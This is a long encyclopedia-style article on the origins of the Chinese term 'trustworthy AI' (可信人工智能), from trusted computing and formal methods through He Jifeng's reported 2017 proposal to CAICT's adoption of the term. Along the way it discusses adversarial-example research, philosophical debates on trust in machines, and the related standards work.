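# The origins of the term "trustworthy AI" (可信人工智能) in China, up to its adoption by CAICT

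## The word "trustworthy" in Chinese computing before 2017

Trustworthy AI (可信人工智能, often shortened to 可信AI) is the Chinese term for artificial intelligence that people have good reason to rely on. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, runs an evaluation program under that name. In its own history, CAICT credits the computer scientist He Jifeng with first proposing the concept in China, at a small scientific meeting in November 2017. This origin is not certain, because much of the story rests on that one account, which CAICT wrote afterwards.

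By 2017, Chinese computer scientists had used the adjective 可信 (kexin) for well over a decade. It combines 可, "can" or "worthy of", with 信, "believe" or "trust". Security engineers usually translate it as "trusted", but it has no settled English equivalent. *高可信软件工程技术* (Chen, Wang and Dong, 2003), an early paper on engineering dependable software, uses "high confidence". Peking University's *The 111 Innovation Base for High Confidence Software Technology* (2017) uses the same phrase for a research base working on "software trustworthiness". *Creditability Evaluation Model Based on Software Behavior Trace* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2012) has "creditability" for the noun 可信性. Mei Hong, also of Peking University, ran a state-funded project from 2012 to 2015 called *Research on Architecture-driven Construction of Trusted Software*. The word "trustworthy" in an English text is therefore weak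 evidence that the Chinese original used 可信, and vice versa.

### Trusted computing and trustworthy software

Two branches of computing already used the word 可信. One of them, trusted computing (可信计算), is a field of security. *可信计算的研究进展概述* (Qing, 2008) describes its aim as giving information systems a reliable and secure environment to run in. Systems usually do this through a chain of checks. When a computer starts, a small piece of protected code computes a fingerprint of the next program to run, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program. The code stores the fingerprint in a protected chip and hands control to that program, which does the same for the next one, and so on up to the operating system. Comparing the stored fingerprints with those of the approved versions then shows whether the machine started with the software it should have. The field is well established in China.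 Beijing University of Technology credits the team of Shen Changxiang, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, with the work behind a series of national standards.

A matching fingerprint shows that nobody has changed a program, but not whether the program is any good. Trustworthy software (可信软件) is the branch concerned with the program's quality. Its standard example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight on 4 June 1996. The software of its inertial reference system failed when it tried to convert a number into a format too small to hold it. A chain of fingerprints would not have revealed the fault, because the rocket was running exactly the software its engineers had installed.

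Researchers knew about this gap, and some tried to close it with security techniques. *一种可信软件设计方法及可信性评价*, a paper on designing trustworthy software, notes that the standard chain of trust cannot guarantee good behavior once a program is running. It proposes placing sensors at checkpoints inside the program and comparing the path the program takes with the path its designers expected. *Trustworthiness of Internet-based software* (2006) divides trust in a program into trust in its identity, capability and behavior. Fingerprints help mainly with identity, and establishing trust in capability and behavior requires some way of reasoning about what a program does.

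### He Jifeng and the proof of programs

He Jifeng spent his career on that kind of reasoning. Born in Shanghai in 1943, he graduated in mathematics from Fudan University in 1965 and began teaching at East China Normal University that year. From 1984 to 1998 he was in Oxford's Programming Research Group, where he worked with the British computer scientist Tony Hoare on formal methods, mathematical techniques for stating what a program must do and proving that it does it. Their book *Unifying Theories of Programming* appeared in 1998. He Jifeng then joined a United Nations University institute in Macau and moved back to Shanghai in 2005. The Chinese Academy of Sciences elected him a member that year, which gives him the title academician (院士).

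A small example shows the book's central idea. A program must make a number larger, where x is the number's value before the program runs and x′ is its value after.

1. The specification is a statement about those two values: x′ > x.
2. The program is the instruction "add one to x". That too is a statement about the two values: x′ = x + 1.
3. The program meets the specification if its statement implies the other one, whatever the values are: x′ = x + 1 ⇒ x′ > x.

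The implication holds for every whole number, so the proof is finished. Hoare and He treated both programs and specifications as logical statements about what an observer can see. Proving a program correct then means showing that the specification allows everything the program can be seen to do, on all inputs rather than only the ones a test tries.

It covers them only under its assumptions, though. Real machines store numbers in a fixed amount of space. In a common 16-bit format, the largest value is 32,767, and adding one to that gives an error or a negative number. The proof above fails there, so an engineer has to add the condition that x is below the limit. Violating a condition of this sort led to the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket. Formal methods are useful in practice in large part because they force people to write such conditions down.

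This method is hard to apply at each step to a neural network that has learned from data. Nobody can write the specification, because there is no known formula for "this picture contains a pedestrian" in terms of the brightness of pixels, which is why the network learns from examples. Training also produces only numerical weights, not a program in the ordinary sense, with steps that a person wrote for a purpose and can reason about one by one.

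Engineers can instead try to prove a narrower property, for instance that a tiny change to a picture never makes the network overlook the pedestrian in it. This property can be stated exactly, and it matters because attackers can construct tiny changes that have this effect, as Wu, Huang and Gong (2020) explain in *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China*. The proof is hard because a typical unit in a network passes its input on if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so a proof may have to consider two cases for each unit. With 100 units there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰, and practical networks have far more units. Wu and colleagues note that checking even simple properties of a network is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast in the worst case as networks grow. Exact verifiers work only on small networks, while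 approximate ones can handle larger networks but raise false alarms. In 2020 Wu and colleagues judged that neither kind was ready for modern deep learning systems.

### The national plan on trustworthy software

At the end of 2007, after He Jifeng's return to Shanghai and about ten years before the meeting of November 2017, the state began a large program on trustworthy software. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the main public funder of basic research, ran it for ten years as a "major research plan". The foundation set aside about 33 million yuan for the opening round in its first call for proposals, *重大研究计划“可信软件基础研究”2007年度项目指南*. The plan funded 102 projects in total, according to its closing review, *“可信软件基础研究”重大研究计划结题综述* (He Jifeng, Shan Zhiguang and colleagues, 2018).

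The review, in wording from early 2018, defines an entity as 可信 if its behavior and the results of that behavior are predictable when it pursues a given goal. Trustworthy software is software whose behavior and results always match what people expect, and which keeps providing its service under disturbance. He Jifeng and colleagues present this as a fairly new concept, built on older ones such as security and reliability, and they stress predictability and controllability. The 2007 call has no one-line definition, but it names correctness, reliability and security among the attributes that make software trustworthy, which is consistent with the review's definition.

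The plan had four parts: measuring trustworthiness, building and verifying software, controlling software as it changes, and constructing trusted environments. The fourth part included trusted computing, with its chains of trust and protected chips, so the plan covered both older uses of 可信.

Measurement, the first item on the list, seems to have had the most practical effect. He Jifeng and colleagues report that a model from the plan, which measures how trustworthy a software development process is, became China's first national standard for software trustworthiness. They also describe a scoring standard for spacecraft software, which changed the final acceptance review from a qualitative judgement to numerical grades. The plan's general framework for assessment starts from the level of trust the user wants and the resources available, then accepts evidence from formal proof, experience,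 engineering practice or a mixture of these. This is already close to how an evaluation program works, with evidence gathered against a list of criteria and a result awarded. It also fits a definition by the security researcher Matt Bishop, adopted in the book *可信软件若干关键技术的研究*, that a system is trustworthy if there is enough credible evidence to believe it will meet its requirements.

He Jifeng's part in the plan is documented only from its end. He is the first author of the closing review and edited a later book on the results, *The Fundamental Research for Trustworthy Software* (2024), so he was clearly near the centre of the work. The review mentions a guiding expert group several times but does not list its members, so it does not show whether he led the plan.

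The same review recommends a successor, a ten-year plan on the trustworthiness of "intelligent software" (智能化软件可信), to open up a field between trustworthy software and artificial intelligence. Its topics would include combining formal methods with data-driven methods. This is the clearest sign in the original plan's own papers that the older term was being extended towards AI, and He Jifeng is the review's first-listed author. It is limited as evidence because the journal received the manuscript on 1 February 2018, more than two months after the meeting at which he is supposed to have proposed trustworthy AI, and because the phrase is not quite the same.

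The software definition of trustworthiness requires a system to behave predictably in pursuit of a given goal. That is a reasonable requirement for a flight controller, but a lending system that consistently rejected applicants from one ethnic group would also meet it. *可信人工智能系统的质量属性与实践* (Li, Liu et al., 2022) examined 34 reviews of research on trustworthy AI and found that they discussed 21 separate qualities. Only six were purely general software qualities, such as maintainability and portability. The rest included fairness, privacy and explainability. The paper concluded that the trustworthiness of traditional software no longer fully describes that of AI systems.

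### The State Council's AI plan of July 2017

The State Council, China's cabinet, released its national AI strategy on 20 July 2017, four months before the November meeting. *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, calls for AI that is 安全、可靠、可控, which Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017), in *Full Translation*, render as "safe, reliable, and controllable". The plan never describes AI itself as 可信. The adjective appears only once, in a passage on social life, where AI is to help promote trustworthy communication (可信交流) between people.

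English sources can mislead on this point. Wu and colleagues write that the 2017 plan stresses careful management of AI's technical and social attributes so that AI is "trustable and reliable". In the Chinese version of their survey, *中国人工智能的伦理原则及其治理技术发展* (2020), the same sentence has only 可靠性 (reliability). The plan's passage on these attributes uses neither word; it is an instruction to officials to anticipate problems and guard against risk. "Trustable" therefore came from the survey's English wording. A likely reason is that the European Union's expert group had published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which the survey cites, in April 2019, and the expression was by then in general use.

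In its July 2017 plan, the State Council called for much of what people later described as trustworthy AI. Machine learning research was to aim for highly explainable AI, and regulators were to hold designers accountable and supervise applications in use. The plan also called for systematic test methods and indicators covering the complexity, risk, uncertainty and explainability of AI products, for testing platforms that serve several sectors, and for safety certification. The State Council described this testing and certification without using the word 可信.

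## He Jifeng's proposal of November 2017 and the evidence for it

The claim that He Jifeng was the first to propose trustworthy AI in China goes back to a sentence in the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, which CAICT published in July 2021 with JD Explore Academy, a research arm of the online retailer JD.com. According to the English translation by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, He Jifeng proposed the concept "in China for the first time" in November 2017, at session S36 of the Xiangshan Science Conferences. CAICT explains the concept as meaning that AI technology itself has trustworthy qualities.

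### Session S36

The Xiangshan Science Conferences (香山科学会议) are a series of small, closed scientific meetings, usually held in the hills north-west of Beijing that give them their name. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the state science commission (now the Ministry of Science and Technology) formally launched them in 1993. The National Natural Science Foundation, which funded the plan on trustworthy software, also supports the series. The organisers choose a theme at the frontier of research, often an interdisciplinary one, and then appoint executive chairs for the session. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, more than 200 meetings in the first ten years drew about 8,000 participants, or around 40 per meeting.

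Some sessions are well documented in public. The University of Hong Kong (2022) lists the theme, four executive chairs and twelve speakers of a session it hosted on brain and cognitive sciences in April 2011. Web searches found no title, chairs, participants or summary for S36, and no text from 2017 that mentions the session. These searches did not cover the conferences' own website, the most likely place for such a record, so one may well exist. Without one, the session's subject is unknown, and the only evidence found for He Jifeng's part in it is what CAICT wrote three years and eight months later.

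The kind of meeting also limits what anyone could confirm, because a talk to a closed room of perhaps 40 people may leave only memories and a few slides, rather than a dated text with fixed wording like a journal article. Someone who was there could confirm that He spoke about trustworthy AI, but could not know from the meeting alone that nobody in China had done so before, which is what "for the first time" means.

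### A second account that is probably not independent

*Explainable AI* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey by researchers at the University of Bedfordshire, lists the "S36 Xiangshan conference", dated November 2017, in its table of AI ethics initiatives by country. The entry does not mention He. The survey labels the table as a translation from another publication, which it also uses for patent figures up to April 2022. It credits those figures to the "China Academy of Communications Research", almost certainly a slightly wrong name for CAICT. The entry therefore probably repeats CAICT's own account, from a text that came after the white paper, rather than providing independent evidence.

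The only new information in the entry is its description of trustworthy AI as having three main elements, "human, information, and physical". The last two terms probably come from "information-physical system" (信息物理系统), which is what Chinese engineers call a cyber-physical system, in which computers monitor and control physical equipment. The three elements would then be people, computing and the physical world, as in a car driven partly by a person and partly by a computer.

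This wording may be unreliable because the table is a rough translation. It gives one of CAICT's requirements for AI as "transparency and release", which CSET translates as "transparent, and explainable". If the three elements do go back to what He said at the session, his idea included people from the start, and CAICT dropped people from its gloss in 2021.

### What "first" could mean

CAICT's sentence could mean that He Jifeng was the first person in China to use the term, to define the concept, or to propose it to the research community. The evidence is different for each reading.

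The claim that He was the first to use the term 可信人工智能 is the easiest to disprove, since a single earlier article or talk with the term in its title would be enough. Chinese computer scientists had been applying 可信 to software and computing for years, so applying it to AI was a small step. Ruling out an earlier use would take a systematic search of Chinese journals and conference programmes up to November 2017, and the searches for S36 did not include one.

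He Jifeng probably did not borrow the phrase from the government, whose formula did not include 可信 (trustworthy). In July 2017 Wang Zhigang, a vice-minister of science and technology, called for AI to develop along a path that was 安全、可靠、可控 (safe, reliable and controllable), in a statement to the state news agency Xinhua that the journal *科技导报* (2017) reprinted. The State Council's plan, released the day before, used the same three adjectives. In October 2018, nearly a year after S36, Xi Jinping asked for the same three qualities, again without 可信, in a speech that CAICT quotes at the start of its white paper.

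The idea may be older in English. Long and colleagues write that trustworthy AI began to attract attention around the mid-2010s, as worries grew about the ethics, transparency and safety of AI, though they quote no early use of the phrase. An earlier English example would raise the possibility that He Jifeng brought in a foreign term rather than coining a Chinese one, but it would not contradict CAICT, which claims priority only within China.

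The white paper explains trustworthy AI only as AI with trustworthy qualities, which is too thin to count as a definition because it doesn't say what these qualities are or how anyone would check for them. The software plan's definition at least let engineers test whether a program behaves predictably. Long and colleagues credit the European Union's expert group with formalizing trustworthy AI in 2019, when it set out four ethical principles and seven requirements that follow from them. He Jifeng may have offered a proper definition at S36, but CAICT's sentence doesn't include one.

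The remaining reading, that He proposed the idea to Chinese researchers, fits the setting best. The Xiangshan meetings exist to discuss new research directions, and an academician who had spent decades on proving programs correct was a natural person to suggest this one. The timing also fits, since He and his colleagues had proposed their follow-up plan on intelligent software by early February 2018.

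Researchers elsewhere also extended the idea of trustworthiness from software to AI. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) applies the older American idea of trustworthy computing to AI systems and treats formal methods as one approach among many. It came more than two years after S36, so it doesn't help establish who was first, but it shows that researchers who prove properties of programs could arrive at trustworthy AI simply by extending their own field. The US National Science Foundation had already made "Trustworthy AI" one of six themes for its new AI institutes in October 2019, emphasizing reliability, explainability, privacy and fairness.

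CAICT also had a reason to favor this account, which gives the name of its evaluation program a distinguished Chinese origin 17 months before the European guidelines. That is a reason to want a second source before repeating as fact that He's proposal was the first. It isn't evidence that the account is false, and a specific claim about a prominent living scientist would be risky to invent.

He Jifeng himself would be the obvious second source. He reportedly published an article called 安全可信人工智能 ("Safe and trustworthy AI") in 2019, but searches found neither its text nor any speech he gave on the subject that year or later. The closest text to a list of problems in his own words is still the set of topics for that follow-up plan. He drew up those topics with colleagues, and they concern intelligent software, so they cannot show what he meant by trustworthy AI in November 2017.

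### Whether a machine can be trusted

CAICT describes trustworthiness as a property of the technology. Many philosophers would object that a machine is the wrong sort of thing to trust, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports that scholars disagree on whether people can trust AI at all.

The objection starts from a distinction the philosopher Annette Baier drew in 1986. People rely on many things, such as an accurate clock, but they trust only those they believe to have some goodwill towards them. A clock that stops disappoints its owner without betraying them. Since an AI system has no goodwill either, people can rely on it but not trust it. Charles Ess, who writes on the ethics of information technology, adds that such systems lack the emotions, moral will and body that trust between people requires. He thinks that someone who mistakes reliance for trust is treating a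 tool as a person, and may then expect too much of it and overlook the people responsible for it.

Wang and Liu (2026), in *How is "Trust" Between Humans and Machines Possible?*, set out these arguments and two attempts to get round them. One is by Maj Tuomela and Solveig Hofmann, who in 2003 broke trust down into conditions that a computer could process. Suppose A needs B to do something. A trusts B in the full sense if A expects B to do it because A believes that B is able to, that a social norm requires B to, and that B willingly accepts the norm. Without the norm, A is only predicting what B will probably do. In the weakest case, called reliance, A judges only that the likely benefit outweighs the risk. Tuomela and Hofmann held that a program could simulate all three attitudes.

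That may be right about A, the one who trusts, but the objection concerns B. A program can follow the rule "if B accepts the norm, expect B to act", but this does not make a machine in B's position able to accept a norm.

The other attempt is Mariarosaria Taddeo's idea of "e-trust", a stable relation between people and technical systems that is based on transparency, reliable performance and evidence anyone can check, and requires no feelings or moral commitments. Wang and Liu answer that this is the same as what Baier calls reliance. They seem to be right, but this matters less for engineering than it might appear, because everything Taddeo lists is worth having in a system that people merely rely on, and an evaluator can test for it without settling what trust is. If 可信 means only "fit to be relied on", Baier's objection does not undermine CAICT's gloss.

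In *Can Artificial Intelligence Serve as Trustee?* (2023), He Li, a philosopher at Fudan University, defends the concept more directly. He Li accepts that earlier defenders failed. They had divided AI systems into grades, or trust into layers, to match some kind of AI with some kind of trust, but had not justified the result. He Li thinks critics and defenders both made the mistake of taking trust between people as their model and looking at it mainly from the side of the person who trusts. He Li proposes instead to identify the traits that make an AI system worthy of trust.

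This is close to CAICT's gloss. It has the advantage of examining the system separately from people's trust in it, which is a fact about them and is often misplaced. But this does not answer Baier's argument. If trust requires goodwill, then a system must have goodwill to be worthy of trust, and AI still does not qualify. To defend the concept, He Li has to show that this requirement applies only between people.

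Wang and Liu, by contrast, accept that what people call trust in AI is really reliance, and argue that good technology is not enough to make that reliance safe. A more reliable system can even give its users a stronger false sense of security. After a long run of correct answers, users who cannot see how the system works mistake familiarity for understanding, stop checking, and are slow to step in when it fails on an unusual case. Designers add to the effect when they give machines a friendly voice or make them seem concerned.

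They also worry about blame. A system that keeps learning may behave in ways its makers could not predict, and many people are involved, from the engineers who train it to the company that uses it. When it does harm, each can blame someone else. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

Wang and Liu propose "meaningful human control" as a remedy, a theory that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed in the debate over autonomous weapons. Its first condition, "tracking", requires the system's behavior to respond to the moral reasons of the people concerned. The second, "tracing", requires that the system's actions can be traced back to at least one person who understood both the technology and the moral stakes.

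Medical AI is one of Wang and Liu's two test cases. For tracking, a model that reads scans would show the doctor how uncertain its answer is, what its training data lacked and which patients it suits, so that the doctor can judge how far to rely on it. For tracing, the hospital would record the version of the model, the scan and the output. If the model misses a tumour, investigators can then find out whether the developer trained it on the wrong patients, the hospital used it on patients it was not meant for, or the doctor ignored a warning. Wang and Liu ask only for a record of who decided what, not for a full explanation of how the network works.

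They also adopt a rule from Frank Flemisch and colleagues about how much to ask of each person:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Nobody should be responsible for more than they can control, or have power over more than they can handle. This rule is fair, but it limits what tracing can achieve. If no doctor can tell when the model is wrong, doctors can fairly bear only a little responsibility. Some responsibility is then left unassigned again unless the developer or the hospital takes it on, or the hospital restricts the model to cases its doctors can check.

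On this view, nobody can establish that an AI system is trustworthy by examining the technology alone, because its trustworthiness depends partly on who controls it and who answers for it. CAICT seems to have partly accepted this in the preface to the same white paper, where it calls for AI with "clear responsibilities", which only people and institutions can take on.

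## Early use by researchers and companies, 2018 to 2020

In the three years after session S36, many Chinese researchers and companies worked on making AI more dependable, but few called this work "trustworthy AI". CAICT gathered much of it under that name in its 2021 white paper, so a tool or slogan from 2019 that appears there is not necessarily an early use of the term.

### Third-generation AI

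In May 2019, Zhang Bo, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and director of Tsinghua University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, announced a research program on "third-generation AI" (第三代人工智能) (Xinhua, *Chinese university aims to bring trust, resilience to next-generation AI*, 2019). *迈向第三代人工智能* (Zhang Bo, Zhu Jun and Su Hang, 2020) sets out the idea in full.

In their account, the first generation of AI relied on human knowledge. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, for example, used rules drawn from 700,000 games played by masters. People can follow the reasoning of such a system, but it works only on well-defined problems. The second generation learns from data and handles photographs and speech far better. But it is easy to fool, and people can't easily see how it reaches its answers. The third generation would combine knowledge with data to produce technology that is 安全、可信、可靠、可扩展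 (safe, trustworthy, reliable and extensible).

Zhang and his colleagues show the weakness of the second generation with a photograph of the Alps. A widely used image classifier, Inception v3, recognised it with 94.39% confidence. The team then altered the picture in three steps:

1. They calculated, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or slightly darker would do more to increase the classifier's error.
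2. They moved every pixel a tiny amount in that direction.
3. They repeated this ten times, each time carrying over part of the direction of the earlier steps.

To a human eye the picture had not changed, but the classifier now called it a dog, with 99.99% confidence.

Such small changes can matter because their effects can add up. Suppose part of a network adds up 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If every pixel's brightness moves up or down at random by one level out of 256, the changes mostly cancel, and the total typically shifts by about 1. An attacker who knows the weights can instead raise the pixels with positive weights by one level and lower the others by one level. Every change then increases the total, which rises by 10,000 × 0.01 = 100.

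Zhang and his colleagues think the deeper cause is that networks learn recurring fragments of pictures rather than meaningful parts of objects. In one network that recognised birds, they found a unit that responded most strongly to a small patch of a bird's head. Altered pictures of people, beer bottles and horses contained similar patches, so the network classified them as birds too. They propose using knowledge to guide learning, so that a system recognises a dog by its legs, head and tail.

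They had made a start on explanation too. One of their methods searches for the smallest part of a network that still gives nearly the same answer for a particular picture, by making this sum as small as possible:

difference from the full network's prediction + penalty for the number of active units

The team doubted whether such after-the-fact explanations match how a network really works, so it also tried training networks on pictures and text together. This was meant to make the networks' internal features correspond to topics people understand.

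For defense, the team trained a second network to estimate an attacker's noise and subtract it from the picture. Ordinary noise filters do this badly because the little noise they leave grows as it passes through the classifier's layers. The Tsinghua team trained its filter to make the classifier's later layers respond as they would to the clean picture, and the filter won a defense competition in 2017. Another method trains several networks to give the same right answer but rank different answers second, which makes it hard to fool them all at once. Zhang and his colleagues concede that most defenses rest on trial and error, and that new attacks soon break many of them.

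This program was called "third-generation AI", and 可信 was one of four qualities it sought. In an interview around the World Artificial Intelligence Conference of July 2020, Zhang told the news outlet 看看新闻Knews that second-generation AI was unsafe, unreliable and 不可信 (untrustworthy). The evidence that he used the word in 2019 is weaker. In Xinhua's English report, the reporter asked how people could be sure that AI was trustworthy, and the weaknesses Zhang named were in explainability and robustness. Zhang also said that Tsinghua researchers had been discussing the future of AI since 2014, so the program's roots predate He Jifeng's proposal, although its vocabulary may not.

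### Testing and verification at other universities

Wu and colleagues came closer to using "trustworthy AI" as the name of a field. In their 2020 survey, they grouped four kinds of technique under the term: testing, verification, interpretation and provenance (keeping records of the data, models and decisions for later audits). They found Chinese work on all four.

Researchers at Beihang University generated realistic-looking patches, small images that could mislead a classifier when stuck on an object such as a lamp post or a hat. Zhejiang University and Alibaba built DEEPSEC, a platform for testing more than a dozen methods of attack and defense. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and elsewhere used decision trees to explain individual predictions. East China Normal University, where He Jifeng began his teaching career, worked with the Chinese Academy of Sciences and others on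 verification.

One verification method in the survey, symbolic propagation, tracks formulas through a network instead of only ranges of numbers. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, one unit outputs x, another outputs 1 − x, and the network adds the two. A verifier that tracks only the ranges calculates that the sum could be as high as 2, so it raises a false alarm if the safety limit is 1.5. With the formulas, the sum is x + (1 − x), which is exactly 1, and the proof succeeds. In large networks the formulas have to be approximate, so false alarms still occur, but usually fewer than with ranges alone.

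This research is the closest to He Jifeng's field. But the label "trustworthy AI" comes from the survey, so it isn't evidence that these groups used the term or had heard of his proposal.

The same difficulty affects the white paper's figure for the growth of research. Using the Web of Science database, CAICT counted nearly five times as many papers on trustworthy AI in 2020 as in 2017. This is good evidence of growing interest worldwide, but little evidence about China. The database covers research from all countries and is strongest on English-language journals, so it could miss much of the use of 可信人工智能 in Chinese. The count also depends on the search terms, since a paper on explaining neural networks may be about trustworthy AI without containing the phrase. Part of the rise must also reflect the growth of AI research overall. If the total number of AI papers had doubled over those years,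 for instance, a fivefold rise would mean that the topic's share had grown only two and a half times.

### What companies called their work

The Chinese entries in the white paper's timeline of company practice include Baidu's AdvBox, Tencent's "Technology for Good" (科技向善), guidelines from the face-recognition company Megvii, and JD's six dimensions of trustworthy AI.

Baidu's AdvBox is a set of tools for attacking neural networks and defending them. It existed by October 2019, when TC260, the national committee for information security standards, described it in its *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper*. To detect an attack, AdvBox alters an incoming picture in different ways, compares the network's answers, and blocks the picture if they differ by more than a set limit. For example, an ordinary picture of a dog still looks like a dog after a slight blur, but an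 attacker's finely tuned noise may stop working. This work fits CAICT's sense of trustworthy AI, but Baidu called it AI security.

"Technology for Good" is further from the term "trustworthy AI". A 2019 article on the news site Huanqiu explained the idea that technology is neither good nor bad in itself, and that what matters is the people who use it. CAICT's emphasis was almost the opposite, since it defined trustworthy AI as a quality of the technology. The white paper is the only source found for Megvii's guidelines, so their date and wording could not be independently confirmed.

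JD is the one company in this group that clearly used the term itself. Its list has six dimensions:

- fairness
- accountability
- value alignment, which usually means that a system's goals agree with human values
- robustness
- reproducibility, or getting the same result when someone repeats the work
- explainability

Zhou Bowen, then president of JD's cloud and AI business, gave this list in an article on the company's blog on 22 January 2020. He called the first three matters of social responsibility and the other three technical challenges. Robustness and reproducibility would have fitted easily into the old definition of trustworthy software, but fairness and value alignment would not. The list omits privacy, which is surprising for an online retailer, but Zhou's later review with other researchers, *Trustworthy AI: From Principles to Practices*, includes it.

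According to CAICT, JD had already presented the six dimensions in October 2019, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. The conference held an AI forum on 21 October, where Malcolm Johnson of the International Telecommunication Union gave a speech, published as *WIC2019* (2019). Searches found no report from the time that JD presented its list there. On 24 November 2020, Sina Technology reported in *京东周伯文谈AI挑战* (2020) that Zhou had given the same six dimensions at the Wuzhen AI forum. He may have spoken about them in both years, since he repeated the list often. Kidron, in *JD is among the Few Companies Able to Provide Internet Infrastructure*, also connects it with his talks at Davos in January 2020 and at the Shanghai conference in July. But it is equally possible that CAICT dated the Wuzhen talk a year too early. The January 2020 article provides the earliest firm date for the list.

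At its Huawei Connect conference in September 2019, Huawei released a white paper on AI security and privacy protection with seven goals, including transparency, fairness and system security. *Huawei releases 'Thinking Ahead about AI Security and Privacy Protection' white paper* (Daily FT, 2019) mentions "trustworthiness" once, in a closing appeal to the industry, and not as the name of Huawei's program. Huawei and Ant Financial (later Ant Group) were among the 29 institutions behind the TC260 white paper, which recommended a standard for the trustworthiness of machine learning models, so both companies were at least associated with the idea by October 2019. Searches found no earlier use of the term by either company, and no text from 2018 to 2020 in which Ant applied it to its own work.

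### The same phrase abroad

By then the phrase was spreading quickly outside China. Starting in 2018, IBM released free software toolkits for what it called "trusted AI". According to TC260, one detects and reduces bias, another tests resistance to attack, and a third helps explain a model's decisions.

The European Union's expert group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The guidelines list seven requirements, which are human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. In June 2019 the G20, which includes China, adopted AI principles that also call for trustworthy AI. The Chinese government had therefore endorsed the phrase internationally about four months before JD's supposed presentation in Wuzhen.

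The same month, on 17 June 2019, the 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会 (2019), the national expert committee on AI governance, issued principles under which AI systems should gradually become auditable, open to supervision, traceable and 可信赖. The last term adds 赖, "rely", to 可信 and also means trustworthy. The State Council's 2017 plan had not used either word to describe AI. Sina Technology's headline about Zhou's 2020 speech also has 可信赖 rather than 可信, so even JD may not have used the exact term that CAICT traces to He Jifeng.

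In October 2017, a month before S36, a joint committee of the international standards organisations ISO and IEC decided to set up an AI subcommittee, SC 42. One of its working groups deals with trustworthiness, and another, on computational methods, had a Chinese convener. According to TC260, a draft report from SC 42 defined trustworthiness as the degree to which AI is dependable and reliable. Developers were to establish it through transparency, verifiability, explainability and controllability. This is more precise than CAICT's one-line explanation of He's proposal.

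China set up its own trustworthiness working group on 6 August 2020. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, places the group under the information security committee but gives the committee's number as TC 28, which belongs to the information technology committee. Xue Yunzhi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Software led the group, with deputies from the companies Intellifusion, SenseTime and Hisense. The group was to study how to test hardware, data, algorithms and whole systems, and planned seven standards and a white paper on trustworthy AI standardization.

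The group also listed earlier work among its achievements, including a 2018 standard for assessing deep learning algorithms. That standard's title does not contain the word "trustworthy". Here too, the group was applying the new name to older work, almost a year before CAICT did so in its white paper.

### He Jifeng or foreign sources?

The foreign influence is much easier to document than He's. Zhou Bowen wrote that the international community had already reached a consensus on the six dimensions, and did not present them as a Chinese idea or as JD's. He overstated the agreement, since the EU's list has seven items and does not name value alignment as one of them, but his claim shows that he was drawing on ideas from abroad. He had also worked at IBM for almost 15 years before joining JD in September 2017, according to Huodongjia's *Bowen Zhou* (2019). IBM's three toolkits correspond to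 fairness, robustness and explainability on JD's list, but he left before IBM released them, so the resemblance may come from a shared literature rather than from his old job.

The case is stronger for the standards group. Its parent subcommittee is numbered SC 42, like the international one, and its planned standards on risk management, ethics and the robustness of neural networks closely match projects that the international subcommittee had already begun. Chinese researchers and companies also encountered the foreign terms directly. IBM's Chinese subsidiary helped write the TC260 white paper alongside Tsinghua, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Ant. The paper's individual authors include a Zhu Jun and a Su Hang, who are probably Zhang Bo's two co-authors.

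Searches found no text from 2018 to 2020 that credits He Jifeng with the term, but this doesn't rule out his influence. People who heard him at a closed meeting had nothing published to cite, and researchers in formal methods, a small field in China, could have picked up the idea from him in conversation. He may well have made some of them more receptive to the phrase when it arrived from abroad with much greater influence. But if his proposal had spread widely by itself, some trace should survive from 2018 or early 2019, before the EU and the G20 made the phrase common. All the firmly dated Chinese uses of "trustworthy AI" described here come after that.

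## How CAICT adopted the term, 2019 to 2021

CAICT was already a large testing organisation when it turned to AI. In June 2019 it had 3,260 employees and 14 research institutes, and it wrote standards, certified products and advised local governments (Shirly Zhang, *Standardization on AI and Big in China*, slides from CAICT's cloud computing and big data institute, 2019). Its AI standards usually start in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA, 中国人工智能产业发展联盟), a group of companies, universities and government agencies.

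Four government bodies, including the science and industry ministries, led the founding of the AIIA in October 2017, a month before session S36. *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (Luong and Arnold, 2021) counts 511 companies among the AIIA's 567 listed members, but state-owned enterprises and government members held nearly half the seats in the alliance's top tier. The AIIA and CAICT are hard to tell apart from outside. Wang Yuntao gives both as his affiliation on the slides *What we do to embrace the Intelligence new norm*, and the two bodies issued their first joint white paper, *人工智能发展白皮书*, in December 2018. The AIIA's name for its tests is therefore good evidence of what CAICT called them.

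### Security before trustworthiness

CAICT's earlier writing on AI was mostly about security (安全, which also means safety). Its AI security white paper, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) excerpted in English that February, covers risks ranging from flaws in algorithms and leaks of personal data to unemployment and the use of AI in war. The paper also treats AI as a tool for security, and its examples include censoring online content and monitoring public opinion, which have nothing to do with whether people can rely on an AI system.

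The same white paper did propose something like the later evaluation program. It called for outside bodies to assess the security of AI products, with shared libraries of test samples, a panel of experts and a public platform for testing and certification. In the translated excerpts, "trustworthy AI" appears only once, in advice that China should take part in standards work at ISO and IEC. The earliest trace of the phrase found in CAICT's own writing refers to an international project, not to He Jifeng, though the translation does not show which Chinese term was used.

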